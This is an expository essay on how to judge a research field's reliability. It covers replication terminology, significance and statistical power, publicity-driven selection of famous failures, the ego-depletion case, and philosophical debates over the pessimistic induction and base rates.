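# Judging a Field's Reliability: Famous Failures, Bad Subfields and Sound Disciplines

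## What it means to call a field reliable

The reliability of a research field is the extent to which its claims hold up when somebody tests them again. People outside a field mostly cannot run those tests, so they judge a new claim by what they remember of older ones. Suppose a reader who can name five psychology findings that later research discredited sees a sixth finding from the field in a newspaper. The reader might hardly trust it at all, because all five of the known cases failed. A defender of psychology might reply with five findings that have lasted for a century. Both are using a handful of remembered cases to judge a whole discipline, and then using that judgment to assess a single new claim. Judging the discipline requires its track record, meaning the share of a defined set of its claims that held up under later testing, and neither has given that number.

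### Repeatable and true

A result can "hold up" in several senses, and researchers have long used the technical words for them inconsistently. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that has organised several large retesting efforts, admitted in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) that some of its own "Reproducibility projects" had collected new data, which most researchers would call replication. The Center now distinguishes three terms. A result is *reproducible* if the same analysis of the same data gives it again, *robust* if other reasonable analyses of the same data give something similar, and *replicable* if new data, gathered to answer the same question, give a consistent answer.

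Each check can fail in its own way. A reproduction may fail because the original data or code is missing, which leaves the result unverified but not refuted, as Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science*. Robustness depends on how much the answer changes with choices such as which observations to exclude. When one project gave 29 teams the same data and question, their results varied substantially. Replication is the hardest of the three to define, because a second study always differs from the first in some respects, such as its participants, place and year. Calling the new study a replication assumes that these differences do not affect the finding, and when the result fails to recur, people often dispute that assumption.

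None of these words means "true", though readers often take them that way. Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016) tried to clear up this confusion in *What does research reproducibility mean?*. Munafò and Davey Smith give an example from cell biology in *Robust research needs many lines of evidence*. Biologists often monitor the activity of cells through a fluorescent protein that the cells produce, taking a brighter dish to mean more active cells. Suppose a researcher adds a compound, not knowing that the compound itself glows, sees the dish brighten and concludes that the compound stimulates the cells. A colleague reruns the analysis on the same readings and gets the same number. Another analyses the readings differently and still finds brightening. A second laboratory repeats the experiment with fresh cells, and its dishes brighten too. The finding would pass all three checks even if the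 cells had not responded to the compound.

A field's replication rate, the share of retested findings that count as replicated, can therefore overstate the field's reliability by counting repeated mistakes as successes. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) points out that two estimates may agree because they reflect one real effect or because they share the same error, and that comparing them does not show which. The rate can also understate reliability. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) lists chance and uncontrolled variables among the reasons a result may fail to recur, and warns against treating one failed replication as a refutation. Researchers still count replications because they can observe whether a result recurs, and because there is little reason, under any interpretation, to believe a result that nobody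 can obtain twice.

### Significance, effect size and power

Many disputed findings rest on significance tests. The researcher starts from a null hypothesis, usually that a treatment makes no difference, and computes a P value. This is the probability of getting data at least as far from the null prediction as the actual data, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the analysis were correct. By convention, a result with a P value of 0.05 or less is called "statistically significant".

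*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 ways of misreading these statistics. The most common is to think that P = 0.01 means the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true. This is wrong because the calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true. A P value may also be small because some other assumption is false, for instance because the researcher tried several analyses and reported only the one that gave a significant result.

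Effect size is how large the difference is. *Effect Estimates, Effect Sizes, Confidence Intervals, and P-values* (Mondal, Sukrita and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drug that lowers systolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg more than a placebo. If patients' readings have a standard deviation (their typical spread around the average) of 10 mmHg, the drug's effect is 0.8 standard deviations. Statisticians call this number Cohen's d, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. A statistically significant difference can also be small. In another of the paper's examples, a difference of 2 units is significant at P = 0.0466, with a d of only about 0.19.

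Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If a weaker drug truly lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg, with the same spread of readings, a trial with 100 patients on the drug and 100 on placebo has about an 80% chance of a significant result. With 25 in each group, the chance drops to about 28%, so most such trials will miss a drug that works. The observed difference in the smaller trial also has to reach nearly 6 mmHg to count as significant, so a small trial that does detect the drug will overstate its effect by some 40% or more. A bigger repeat will then find a smaller effect, even if nobody did anything wrong beyond running too small a study and publishing it because the result was significant.

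### The replication crisis

Methodologists complained about these problems for decades before many people listened. Warnings about the selective publication of significant results go back at least to 1959, and by the 1970s critics such as the psychologist Paul Meehl were attacking the reliance on significance tests. Nosek and colleagues recount that the median power of published psychology studies was often below 50%, yet 90% or more of their primary outcomes were significant. That is hard to explain unless researchers and journals were leaving out failures or researchers were adjusting analyses to get significant results. In 2005 John Ioannidis argued that false positives were too common in many areas of science. Then in 2011 Daryl Bem, an eminent social psychologist, published nine experiments that he claimed showed people responding to stimuli before the stimuli appeared. In *Changing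 Practices and Priorities in Social Psychological Research Methods and Reporting*, Giner-Sorolla (2025) explains that this paper did more damage than other odd papers because it appeared in social psychology's highest-impact empirical journal, reported significant results in eight of the nine studies, and was structured like any other article there. Critics therefore attacked the rules that had allowed its publication. Bem and a research assistant later acknowledged that they had also run an unrecorded number of failed studies. Over the following years, teams of researchers repeated published studies in bulk, first in psychology and then in other fields, including economics and cancer biology. A surprising number of these replications failed, and the period became known as a crisis, though some psychologists prefer to call it a revolution or a renaissance.

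### Four choices behind a track record

Evidence can't confirm or refute the claim that a field is reliable until the speaker specifies four things.

A field's reliability depends partly on which claims are counted. The set of all published claims is enormous and largely unread. The New York Times (2026) puts the world's output at more than 10 million studies and other publications a year. The claims that specialists now rely on form a much smaller set, which years of argument have already sifted. The public hears a different set, which journalists and press offices pick for their own reasons. Nobody has a good estimate of reliability for all published claims. Nosek and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever determine with confidence how replicable psychology as a whole is, because its literature is large, keeps changing and has "ill-defined boundaries".

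The speaker must also choose a unit to judge. A paper often makes several claims, and the *glossary* of repliCATS, a University of Melbourne project that collects judgements of published research, warns that the claim in an abstract sometimes differs from the claim the paper tested. The unit can also be larger. Steven Goodman of Stanford suggested that the National Academies committee look past the failure rate of individual studies to the cumulative evidence and whether it converges on the truth, which brings the unit closer to a theory.

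The next step is to decide how much weight each claim gets. Five claims from one paper may be right or wrong together, so an analyst may prefer to count each paper once, however many claims it makes. An analyst may also give more weight to papers that other researchers cite heavily.

The last thing to settle is the test of success. Alongi and colleagues cite a 2025 review that catalogued 50 ways of quantifying replicability. The most common test is whether the new result is significant in the same direction as the old one, but it can give odd results near the significance threshold. The National Academies give the example of an original study with P = 0.049 and a repeat with P = 0.051, which counts as a failure even though the two results may be almost identical. When Tyner and colleagues (2026) applied thirteen tests to one collection of retested papers in *Investigating the replicability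 of the social and behavioural sciences*, the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the test.

An invented field of 100 papers, all of them retested, illustrates all four choices. Specialists rely on 30 of the papers, newspapers covered another 10, and the remaining 60 have few readers. We first count only the main claim of each paper, weight the papers equally, and call a retest a success if the result is significant again in the same direction. By that standard, 24 of the 30 relied-on papers pass, as do 3 of the 10 newspaper papers and 30 of the 60 little-read ones, so the field's track record is 57%.

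Suppose each paper also makes a secondary claim. Of these claims, 75 pass, and in 45 papers both claims pass. The papers are divided evenly among four theories, whose main claims pass 20, 15, 14 and 8 times out of 25. Each relied-on paper has 100 citations, each newspaper paper 40 and each little-read paper 10. In 40 of the 57 successful retests, the new effect is at least half the size of the original. When the old and new data are merged, 72 of the main claims are significant.

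| What changes from the starting point | Track record |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% |
| Claims: only papers that specialists rely on | 80% |
| Claims: only papers that newspapers covered | 30% |
| Unit: every claim separately, two per paper | 66% |
| Unit: whole papers, with both claims passing | 45% |
| Unit: theories, with most of their main claims passing | 75% |
| Weights: papers weighted by citations | 71% |
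| Test: significant again and at least half the original size | 40% |
| Test: old and new data merged and still significant | 72% |

A critic of this field could cite 30% and a defender 80% while agreeing about every paper. But the figures are not all equally good. The merged test is generous because it counts the original results, which were all positive, as part of the evidence for themselves. Taking a majority vote within a theory is crude because some theories depend on a single experiment. Which claims to count also depends on who is asking. The 30% is most relevant to a reader who saw the sixth finding in a newspaper, while the 80% is more useful to a student who saw it in a specialist review.

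### Disciplines, subfields and their borders

Real fields are less tidy than the invented one, which had exactly 100 papers and no doubtful members. It is harder to say even what holds them together. Hammarfelt, in an encyclopedia entry on disciplines, argues that a discipline is first of all an institution, with its own departments, degrees, journals and job market. Its departments train students and hire graduates to train the next generation. Some scholars also require a discipline to be large. By the sociologist Jerry Jacobs's definition, physics qualifies because most universities teach it, while astronomy is a doubtful case.

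A discipline can hold together as an institution even if its members share little intellectually. Hammarfelt cites the historian Kurt Danziger on psychology, which took in areas such as personality and motivation partly because a broad discipline strengthened the profession. Danziger judged that it was much easier to annex such areas "institutionally than to assimilate them intellectually". A common degree and department are therefore weak grounds for expecting everyone who has them to be equally reliable, though they do not show that reliability varies either.

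A subfield is a part of a discipline marked off by topic, method or research community. A subfield defined by its community is close to what sociologists of science call a specialty, a fairly small group who study the same topics, go to the same conferences, and read and cite one another. Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer in measuring science, estimated that such a group has about 100 authors, and later estimates run from 250 to 600. Even at this scale, the edges are "vague and fading rather than sharp", according to *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications* (2019).

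A subfield's borders also depend on how it is defined. Social psychology, as Giner-Sorolla notes, has one version in psychology and another in sociology. In the 1920s Floyd Allport set up the psychological version around the individual, while explanations in terms of groups stayed in sociology. The two versions would count as one subfield if sorted by topic, but as two if sorted by department.

Arhiliuc, Guns and Engels (2025), in *Comparing Disciplinary Classifications in SSH*, measured how often different ways of assigning publications to disciplines disagree. They classified 152,133 publications by Flemish scholars in the social sciences and humanities in three ways, by the authors' departments, by the journal or book, and by the text itself. For 26% of the publications, the department and journal labels did not overlap at all. The text agreed with the journal more often than with the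 department, but journal labels were also rough. Among outlets with more than 50 publications, fewer than half had a label that fitted over 90% of their contents. Law publications stayed mostly within law, whereas sociology publications were spread across many disciplines. The sample covers one region and leaves out most of natural science, so the 26% may not hold elsewhere.

Grouping journals by citations also changes the boundaries between fields. Scopus, a large database of research publications, lists 23% of journals under medicine. *Periodical embeddings uncover hidden interdisciplinary patterns in the subject classification scheme* (2025) grouped journals by their citation patterns instead. The largest cluster held 6% of journals, and some fields that Scopus separates fell into one cluster.

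Anyone who reports a rate for a discipline has to decide which papers belong to it. Tyner and colleagues sorted 54 journals into six disciplines "for expository purposes", placing criminology under sociology and marketing under business. Their rate for psychology comes from papers in thirteen journals, including health journals. Selecting papers by staff in psychology departments would have produced a different set.

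## How publicity selects which failures become known

The newspaper reader with five discredited psychology findings in mind knows of them because they became famous, so they are not a random sample from the journals. Typically, a laboratory gets a surprising result, a prominent journal publishes it, and reporters cover it. The coverage makes the finding an attractive target for other researchers to retest, and if the retest fails, reporters have a second story. A dull finding can drop out at any of these steps, and a surprising one that survives its retest may drop out at the last. Each step can therefore introduce a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the way a case turned out affects whether people see it.

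Researchers have measured only parts of this chain. There is some evidence, with serious weaknesses, that the press tends to cover findings that are less likely to replicate, and that journals slightly prefer replications that contradict the original study. It is also plausible that journals hold surprising papers to a lower standard and that researchers prefer to retest surprising findings, but the evidence for both is indirect.

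### From 25% to 86%

A hypothetical field has 1,000 published findings. Of these, 900 are routine, and 80% of the routine ones would hold up under a retest. The other 100 are surprising, and only 30% would hold up. So 180 routine findings and 70 surprising ones would fail, which makes the field's true failure rate 25%.

Researchers publicly retest 1% of the routine findings and 40% of the surprising ones. On average, 1.8 of the 9 retests of routine findings fail, as do 28 of the 40 retests of surprising findings, so about 61% of all retests fail. Reporters then cover every failure but only a quarter of the successes.

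| Stage | Hold up | Fail | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 750 | 250 | 25% |
| Publicly retested | 19.2 | 29.8 | 61% |
| Reported to the public | 4.8 | 29.8 | 86% |

Every retest in this example was accurate and every news story was true, yet the public hears of six failures for each success. Nearly all the known failures (28 of 29.8) come from the surprising tenth of the field. The reporting step multiplies the ratio of failures to successes by four, whatever researchers chose to retest, and on its own would have raised the share of failures from 25% to 57%.

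A reader cannot infer the field's overall failure rate from the 86% alone. Suppose that in another field 61% of all findings would fail if retested, and researchers choose which ones to retest at random. With the same reporting, the public would again hear that 86% of retests fail, though most findings in the first field are sound and most in the second are not. To tell the two fields apart, the reader would have to know how researchers chose what to retest.

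The rates are invented, and some real fields have a failure rate higher than 25%. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* retested claims from a systematic sample of papers, and only 49.3% of the papers replicated. Publicity can exaggerate the failure rate less when half of the findings fail. The same reporting habits would make a 50% failure rate look like 80%.

### Publication and citation

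In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) suggest that reviewers are willing to accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. They studied 80 papers from three large replication projects, which covered leading psychology journals, leading economics journals, and *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Before the replications began, experts had bet in prediction markets on which results would replicate, and the market prices predicted the outcomes well. Papers that the experts had doubted also had more citations. Since outside experts could identify the weak papers, the reviewers presumably could too.

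They add that they cannot test this explanation, and they did not see the papers that journals rejected. A simpler explanation is that odd results are more likely to be flukes and also attract citations, so the pattern could appear even if reviewers treated every paper alike. A commenter made this point under a blog post in which Gelman and Ting (2024) criticised how the result had reached the public. The press release described papers that fail as "cited 153 times more", when the difference was 153 citations, not a multiple of 153. Carol Ting also objected to labelling a paper nonreplicable because one retest missed a significance threshold.

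The evidence for the citation gap is not very strong either. The gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, although the differences among the three projects were not statistically significant. In the psychology project alone, the gap was small and not significant.

A failed replication does little to a paper's later reputation among researchers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in citations afterwards, and only 12% of the later citing papers they checked acknowledged the failure. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* likewise found that citations adjusted little after 95 psychology replications. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) used a larger sample of 228 papers that had failed to replicate, and did find a decline, averaging 14%. A student who learns about a finding from the papers that cite it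 may therefore never hear that it failed to replicate, while newspaper readers may hear mostly about the failures.

### Press coverage

The most direct attempt to link media coverage with unreliability used a model to score far more papers than anyone could retest. In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Youyou, Yang and Uzzi (2023) trained the model on the text of 388 studies that researchers had already tried to replicate, so that it learned which word patterns went with successful replication. They then used it to estimate the chance of replication for each of 14,126 papers, nearly everything that six leading psychology journals had published over twenty years.

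The average was 42%, and papers with more media attention scored lower. Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the "Replication Crisis"* (2023), an account from Uzzi's business school, describes media attention as the biggest correlate of predicted failure. Notre Dame News' *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research* gives Yang's explanation that surprising results replicate less often and get more coverage.

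Personality psychology averaged 55%, organisational psychology 50% and developmental psychology 36%. Social psychology averaged 37%, according to Big Think. Experiments averaged 39%, compared with 50% for other kinds of study.

These figures are predictions, and other researchers soon found problems with the model. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found 37 duplicate entries among the 388 training studies. Duplicates can inflate a model's measured accuracy, because the same paper may appear in both the training and test data. Three papers also had contradictory labels, with one replication counted as a success and another as a failure. After they removed these entries and retuned the model, it classified 70% of papers correctly, up from 68%. But the average for developmental psychology rose notably, so at least one of the subfield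 figures depended on the errors.

Their other criticism is harder to address. They compared the model's scores with 220 measures of writing style and found that 75 were significantly correlated with them, when about 11 would be expected by chance. Only five remained significant after a correction for testing so many measures, but some of the links were fairly strong. For example, papers that named more people, places and organisations tended to get lower scores. The study had assigned papers to subfields mainly by journal, so a journal's house style could raise or lower the score of a whole subfield.

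Style could also distort the result about the press. If journalists prefer lively papers and the model gives lively writing lower scores, coverage will correlate with predicted failure even if the covered findings are no less true. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it cannot be ruled out from the scores. The psychologist Molly Crockett led a second critique. Her co-authors explain in AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* that the model had learned from a very small set of papers, and that the 14,126 papers it scored came from very different journals and subfields. Later attempts have not settled the matter, and three newer systems described in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* failed to tell replicable claims from non-replicable ones.

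There is less evidence from actual results. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* compared 156 studies that had appeared in newspapers with later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. The meta-analyses agreed with 48.7% of the studies overall, 34.0% of the 53 that were the first on their question, and 56.3% of the 103 follow-up studies. Readers who mostly see first reports will therefore see findings that are less likely to hold up. But showing that newspapers choose badly would also require the agreement rate for studies they ignored.

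By contrast, in one comparison from *Visualization toolkits for enriching meta-analyses*, cancer biology studies that replicated fully had higher Altmetric scores, a measure of online attention, than studies that replicated partly or not at all. The comparison was there to illustrate a way of plotting data and is not a formal test, but it is a reason not to assume that what may be true of psychology's press coverage is true of every field's.

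### The choice of what to retest

Researchers retest very little of what they publish. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a survey of 100 leading psychology journals in which replications made up 1% of published studies. When retests are this rare, who chooses the studies to retest matters a great deal. A researcher with time for one replication has a reason to pick a well-known study, and may get more attention by picking one that looks likely to fail. Some large projects avoid this by setting a selection rule in advance, such as taking experimental papers from certain journals and years. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used only such projects, and left out the Many Labs projects because researchers had selected the studies themselves.

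Highly cited medical studies can be used to check whether fame attracts retests. In *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, Ioannidis (2005) examined 49 studies of treatments and preventive measures, each cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 claimed that the intervention worked. Later studies, which were larger or better controlled, contradicted 7 of the 45 claims and supported 20. They found that another 7 had overstated the effect, for instance because the benefit was at most half as large or soon wore off. The remaining 11 had gone largely unchallenged.

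One of the contradicted findings came from the Nurses' Health Study, which followed 48,470 women and found a 44% lower risk of coronary disease events among those receiving hormone therapy. The women had not been randomly assigned to the therapy, so those who took it may have differed from the others in ways that affected their hearts. A randomised trial of 16,608 women later found that hormones raised the risk of coronary events by 29%. Later research contradicted or weakened five of the six non-randomised studies in the collection, compared with 9 of the 39 randomised trials.

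The 14 troubled findings out of 45 can't show the effect of fame without a comparison, so Ioannidis paired each of the 49 famous studies with a less cited one from the same journal and year, randomised if the famous one was randomised. The comparison studies had a median of 157 citations. Later research contradicted 2 of them and found weaker effects for 8, a total of 10 out of 49, compared with 14 of the 49 famous studies. The odds ratio was 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 4.0. These data are compatible with famous studies being somewhat more reliable than the others, or a good deal less.

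Ioannidis's own counts give little support to his suggestion that strong interest in a question makes an eventual larger trial more likely. Among studies with positive findings, 24% of the famous ones (11 of 45) and 21% of the less cited ones (8 of 38) had gone unchallenged, so fame made no visible difference to whether anyone had checked. However, the less cited studies had appeared in the same elite journals and were hardly obscure. A comparison with ordinary journals might show that publicity affects which findings get checked, but for now the 1% and 40% in the worked example are guesses.

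### The report of the outcome

Once researchers have run a replication, they have to get it published. Berinsky, Druckman and Yamamoto showed descriptions of hypothetical studies to political science professors in the United States. The professors thought statistically significant results were about 20 percentage points more likely to be published than non-significant ones. They also thought replications that contradicted earlier work were more likely to be published than those that agreed with it, which the researchers call a "gotcha bias". This second difference was notably smaller.

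A small preference at journals could not produce the four-to-one ratio in the worked example, so most of it would have to come from press coverage. How much more often reporters cover failures than successes is an open question. If they covered half the successes instead of a quarter, failures would make up 76% of the retests the public hears about, and if they covered all the successes, 61%.

Successes can also disappear for technical reasons. One researcher who commented on Gelman and Ting's post had worked on a successful replication in a 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies. Later analyses of the project repeatedly left that replication out, mostly because the original result had not been significant.

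The press can also distort a failure by treating it as final. In *Forcing a Deterministic Frame on Probabilistic Phenomena*, Ting and Greenland criticise coverage of the same 2015 project for presenting single attempts as definitive successes or failures.

### The case of ego depletion

Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just exerted self-control do worse on the next task that requires it. The psychologist Roy Baumeister made the theory famous. Its fame owed little to surprise, since the theory explained "something everyone intuitively felt", as the psychologist Michael Inzlicht put it in Mindset Online's *Roy Baumeister's willpower research was the most cited in psychology*. Popular findings can evidently attract scrutiny as well as odd ones.

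In 2016 Martin Hagger, who had earlier written a meta-analysis that supported ego-depletion theory, coordinated a test of it in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. The effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. The blogger Neuroskeptic covered the failure under the headline *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?* in *Discover*. Two weeks earlier, other researchers had reported signs of bias in the published studies on whether glucose restores self-control.

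Defenders of the theory did not accept that it was finished, though by then they had moved away from the idea that willpower runs out. A first-person defence, Unsafe Science's *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, explains that people conserve their remaining energy, much as someone with tired muscles can still make a full effort for money. This version is harder to test, because a motivated participant may perform well even when depleted.

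Vohs and colleagues then tested ego depletion again in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), using two procedures with 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. The effect was 0.06 and not significant. The data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of around 0.3. When the team included the participants their rules had excluded, the effect became significant but was still tiny, at 0.08.

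In contrast, the latest large test, *Revisiting Ego Depletion* by Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), found effects of 0.31 to 0.35 across several laboratories, with almost no variation between them. They stress the importance of how heavily the first task taxes self-control. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two projects. The 2021 estimate, based on 3,531 participants, has a margin of error of roughly 0.07 either way, and a study of that size would be very unlikely to miss an effect of 0.3. Either a more demanding first task produces a real effect or the newer study differs in some other way that matters. Replication by other teams would help to show which.

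The evidence for ego depletion is mixed. The procedures in the two large failed tests produce little or no effect, but a stronger procedure has produced a modest one. A reader who remembers only the 2016 headline would count the theory as a plain failure.

### Whether prominent work is a field's best

A critic could accept that publicity picks out unusual cases and still argue that famous failures should count for more. Leading journals reject most submissions, and researchers choose which papers to cite, so the findings that are published there and widely cited ought to be the field's best. If many of those fail, the critic might say, the rest must be worse.

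This only follows if prominent papers are more reliable than others, and there is little sign that they are. Among the 80 papers Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied, those that failed to replicate had more citations. Youyou and colleagues found no relation between a paper's predicted replicability and either its citations or the prestige of its authors' university. Ioannidis could not detect a difference in reliability between famous clinical studies and comparable but less cited ones. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, whose data included 190 replication attempts, also found that citations and journal rankings are weak guides to research quality.

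The critic can reply that authors' records do seem somewhat informative, since Youyou and colleagues found that papers by researchers with more publications and citations scored higher. Most of these studies also compared papers within leading journals, so they don't show whether leading journals as a group are more reliable than obscure ones.

Famous failures are fair grounds for criticizing the editors and reviewers who helped make the findings famous. Experts in the prediction markets could often tell which papers would fail, yet good journals had published them. It is also reasonable to worry more about a mistaken claim that thousands of researchers cite than about one that nobody reads. But neither point shows how often the field's other findings fail. In the worked example, 70% of the surprising findings fail, compared with 20% of the routine ones. A critic who took the surprising findings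 for the field's best work would wrongly expect the routine ones to fail even more often.

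## What a list of famous failures can prove

People use lists of failures to argue for two different conclusions, and selective publicity undermines only one of the arguments. The other argument is against the claim that a field's accepted results are always right. One wrong result refutes that claim, and further examples add nothing to the refutation. For clinical medicine, the finding that hormone therapy protects the heart is enough, even if a critic picked this famous finding because it was wrong.

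The newspaper reader with five discredited psychology findings wants to draw a different conclusion, that most of the field's results are wrong. The five findings then have to serve as a sample of those results, so how the reader came across them matters a great deal.

Most defenders of a field say only that its results are usually right, and a handful of exceptions cannot refute that. Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, draws a comparison with the claim that high scores on standardised tests predict success at college. A few high scorers who fail their courses don't undermine that claim, because they may be outliers. Failures would undermine it if they made up a large share of all high scorers, but to show that, a critic would need to know how the others did.

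A counterexample also has to be a real failure. Mizrahi points out that scientists have sometimes abandoned theories for reasons other than falsity, so an abandoned theory is not necessarily false. Ego depletion would be a risky counterexample for a critic of psychology to use, since the latest large test found an effect.

### The pessimistic induction

The most ambitious argument from a list of failures is the pessimistic induction, which concludes that today's theories throughout science are probably false because most successful theories of the past turned out false. The idea was already popular in the 1890s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* quotes Tolstoy, who expected later generations to see some of his century's science much as his contemporaries saw medieval scholasticism.

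The modern debate begins with Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). He challenged scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe directly. Realists often argue that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan answered with a list of twelve once-successful theories whose central entities, according to current science, do not exist. These entities included phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought burning things gave off; caloric, a fluid that physicists identified with heat; and the optical ether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. Some of these theories were impressively successful. Fresnel's ether theory of light predicted a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow, and experimenters found it there.

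Laudan added that for every highly successful past theory whose central entities we still believe exist, one could find "half a dozen" whose central entities we no longer believe exist. He introduced this ratio with "I daresay" and did not count the theories. Earlier in the paper, he admitted that a proper test would require an extensive search of the historical record, which he could not do there.

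Philosophers disagree about whether Laudan meant his list as counterexamples or as a sample. Brad Wray reads it as counterexamples, in which case a single successful but false theory would have been enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the history of science would then play no real part in the argument, since one present-day example would do as well as twelve old ones. Laudan certainly knew the difference, because he noted when discussing a related realist claim that isolated exceptions would refute it if it was meant to hold always but not if it was meant to hold usually, whereas a broad range of exceptions would count against either version.

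The pessimistic induction can be read as an argument from a sample, with roughly the following steps, adapted from a version in Ruhmkorff's *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*.

1. Suppose that most of the theories scientists accept today are true.
2. Most theories that scientists accepted in the past differ from today's in important ways, so most past theories were false.
3. Today's theories resemble past ones in the respects that matter, so most of them are probably false too.
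4. This contradicts the supposition, so it is not the case that most of today's theories are true.

A more direct argument would use today's theories to show that the old ones were false, then conclude that today's theories are false too, which would remove the reason for calling the old ones false. The critic avoids this problem by only supposing that today's theories are true and showing that this supposition undermines itself.

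Ruhmkorff thinks the argument still undermines itself, because step 3 is an induction, and scientists use induction to reach the theories that the argument would give us reason to distrust. A critic of one field can avoid this problem by using methods that do not depend on that field's results.

Realists often attack step 2 by denying that the old theories were simply false. Fresnel's equations for how light reflects survived in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, although Maxwell gave a very different account of what light is. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos argue more generally that the parts of old theories that produced their successes have mostly lasted. Kyle Stanford objects that they use today's theories to decide both which parts produced the successes and which were true, so the two were bound to match. Psillos replies that one can often identify the parts that produced the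 successes without hindsight, as Einstein could with Newton's law of attraction. The dispute matters for experimental fields too, because a retest may discredit a researcher's explanation but leave the original observations intact.

### Hand-picked theories

Laudan did not choose his twelve theories at random. Peter Vickers later compiled a list of 20 cases, meant to be harder for realists, in which false theories had made successful new predictions. Vickers was looking for false theories, so every theory on his list is false. Mizrahi calls both lists cherry-picked, intentionally or not, and argues that we can learn nothing from them about what share of successful theories are false.

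Mizrahi had earlier collected 124 instances of the word "theory" from reference works such as the *Oxford Dictionary of Biology* and drawn 40 of them at random. He classified 72% as accepted theories, 15% as abandoned and 12% as under debate. He concluded that a random sample, if anything, supports optimism.

The weak point is the sampling frame, the list from which the sample is drawn. Ruhmkorff points out that three of Mizrahi's four sources were not mainly historical. A dictionary of biology explains what biologists think now, so it may leave out many theories they have given up. Choosing entries at random from such a book removes the chooser's bias but not the book's. The newspaper reader has the opposite problem, since newspapers may report failures and pass over successes.

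Another difficulty is that a theory still accepted today may fail tomorrow. Counting it as a success assumes what the pessimist denies, but leaving it out would bias the sample towards failure. Ruhmkorff suggests borrowing a method from medicine. When a study of cancer patients ends, researchers record how long each surviving patient has lived since the study began tracking them, without assuming that the patient is cured. Similarly, a theory that has stood for a century would count as having survived longer than one that has stood for ten years, though nobody has refuted either.

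### Old theories

The theories on Laudan's list also all date from before the twentieth century. In *How the Growth of Science Ended Theory Change*, Fahrbach (2009) argues that this makes them a poor guide to the present because science has grown exponentially. He estimates that the numbers of papers and scientists have doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries. If the doubling time is 20 years, only 5% of all papers were published more than 86 years ago. Fahrbach places the theories used to support the pessimistic induction in roughly that first 5%. He says that critics would struggle to find even one or two comparably successful theories that scientists have accepted and then abandoned in the last 50 to 80 years. Seungbae Park likewise argues that twentieth-century theories greatly outnumber earlier ones and that most of their central terms refer to things we still believe in.

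Wray replies that earlier scientists could have made the same argument. In 1950, somebody could have dismissed the failures from before 1890 as a small and outdated sample, and pointed out that most theories since 1890 were still accepted. Wray thinks later events would have proved that person wrong. Florian Müller adds that more papers don't necessarily mean proportionally more progress, because basic results usually take less work than advances in a mature science.

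The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Wray treats science as equally far from the truth at every date. By his reasoning, Einstein's general relativity would be as likely to be overturned as Aristotle's crystalline spheres, although the evidence for it is far better. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on the evidence for particular theories rather than on the growth of science. Fahrbach also puts more weight on evidence in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, where he argues that each of today's best theories has far more predictive success than any refuted theory had.

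When a critic lists a discipline's failures from twenty years ago, its defenders can fairly call the list out of date if researchers now work differently, but they need to say what has changed. It isn't enough that the field has published a great deal since, or that few of its recent results have failed, because recent results have had less time to fail.

### Base rates

Suppose historians overcame all these difficulties and found that six of every seven successful past theories were false. Realists would still have a reply. Lewis (2001) first made it against the induction in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, and *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) explains it with a medical test. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. The test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 will test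 positive, but only one will be ill. The test is fairly accurate, but most positives are false because the disease is so rare.

Success may be a similar test for truth. Suppose every true theory succeeds, and so do 5% of false ones. If past scientists proposed 121 theories and only one was true, that one succeeded along with 6 of the 120 false ones, which is Laudan's ratio of six to one. Now suppose half of the theories scientists propose today are true. Success is no better a test than before, but about 95% of today's successful theories would be true. The two periods differ in the base rate, the share of all proposed theories that are true.

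Even a random sample of past theories would not show how many present theories are true. Magnus and Callender compare it to pouring half the balls from one urn into another and drawing only from the second. The draws describe the first urn only if both urns contain the same mix, and the two sides disagree about whether past and present theories contain the same mix of true and false ones. Magnus and Callender also don't see how anyone could find out the base rates, since it is unclear even how to count theories, such as how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were.

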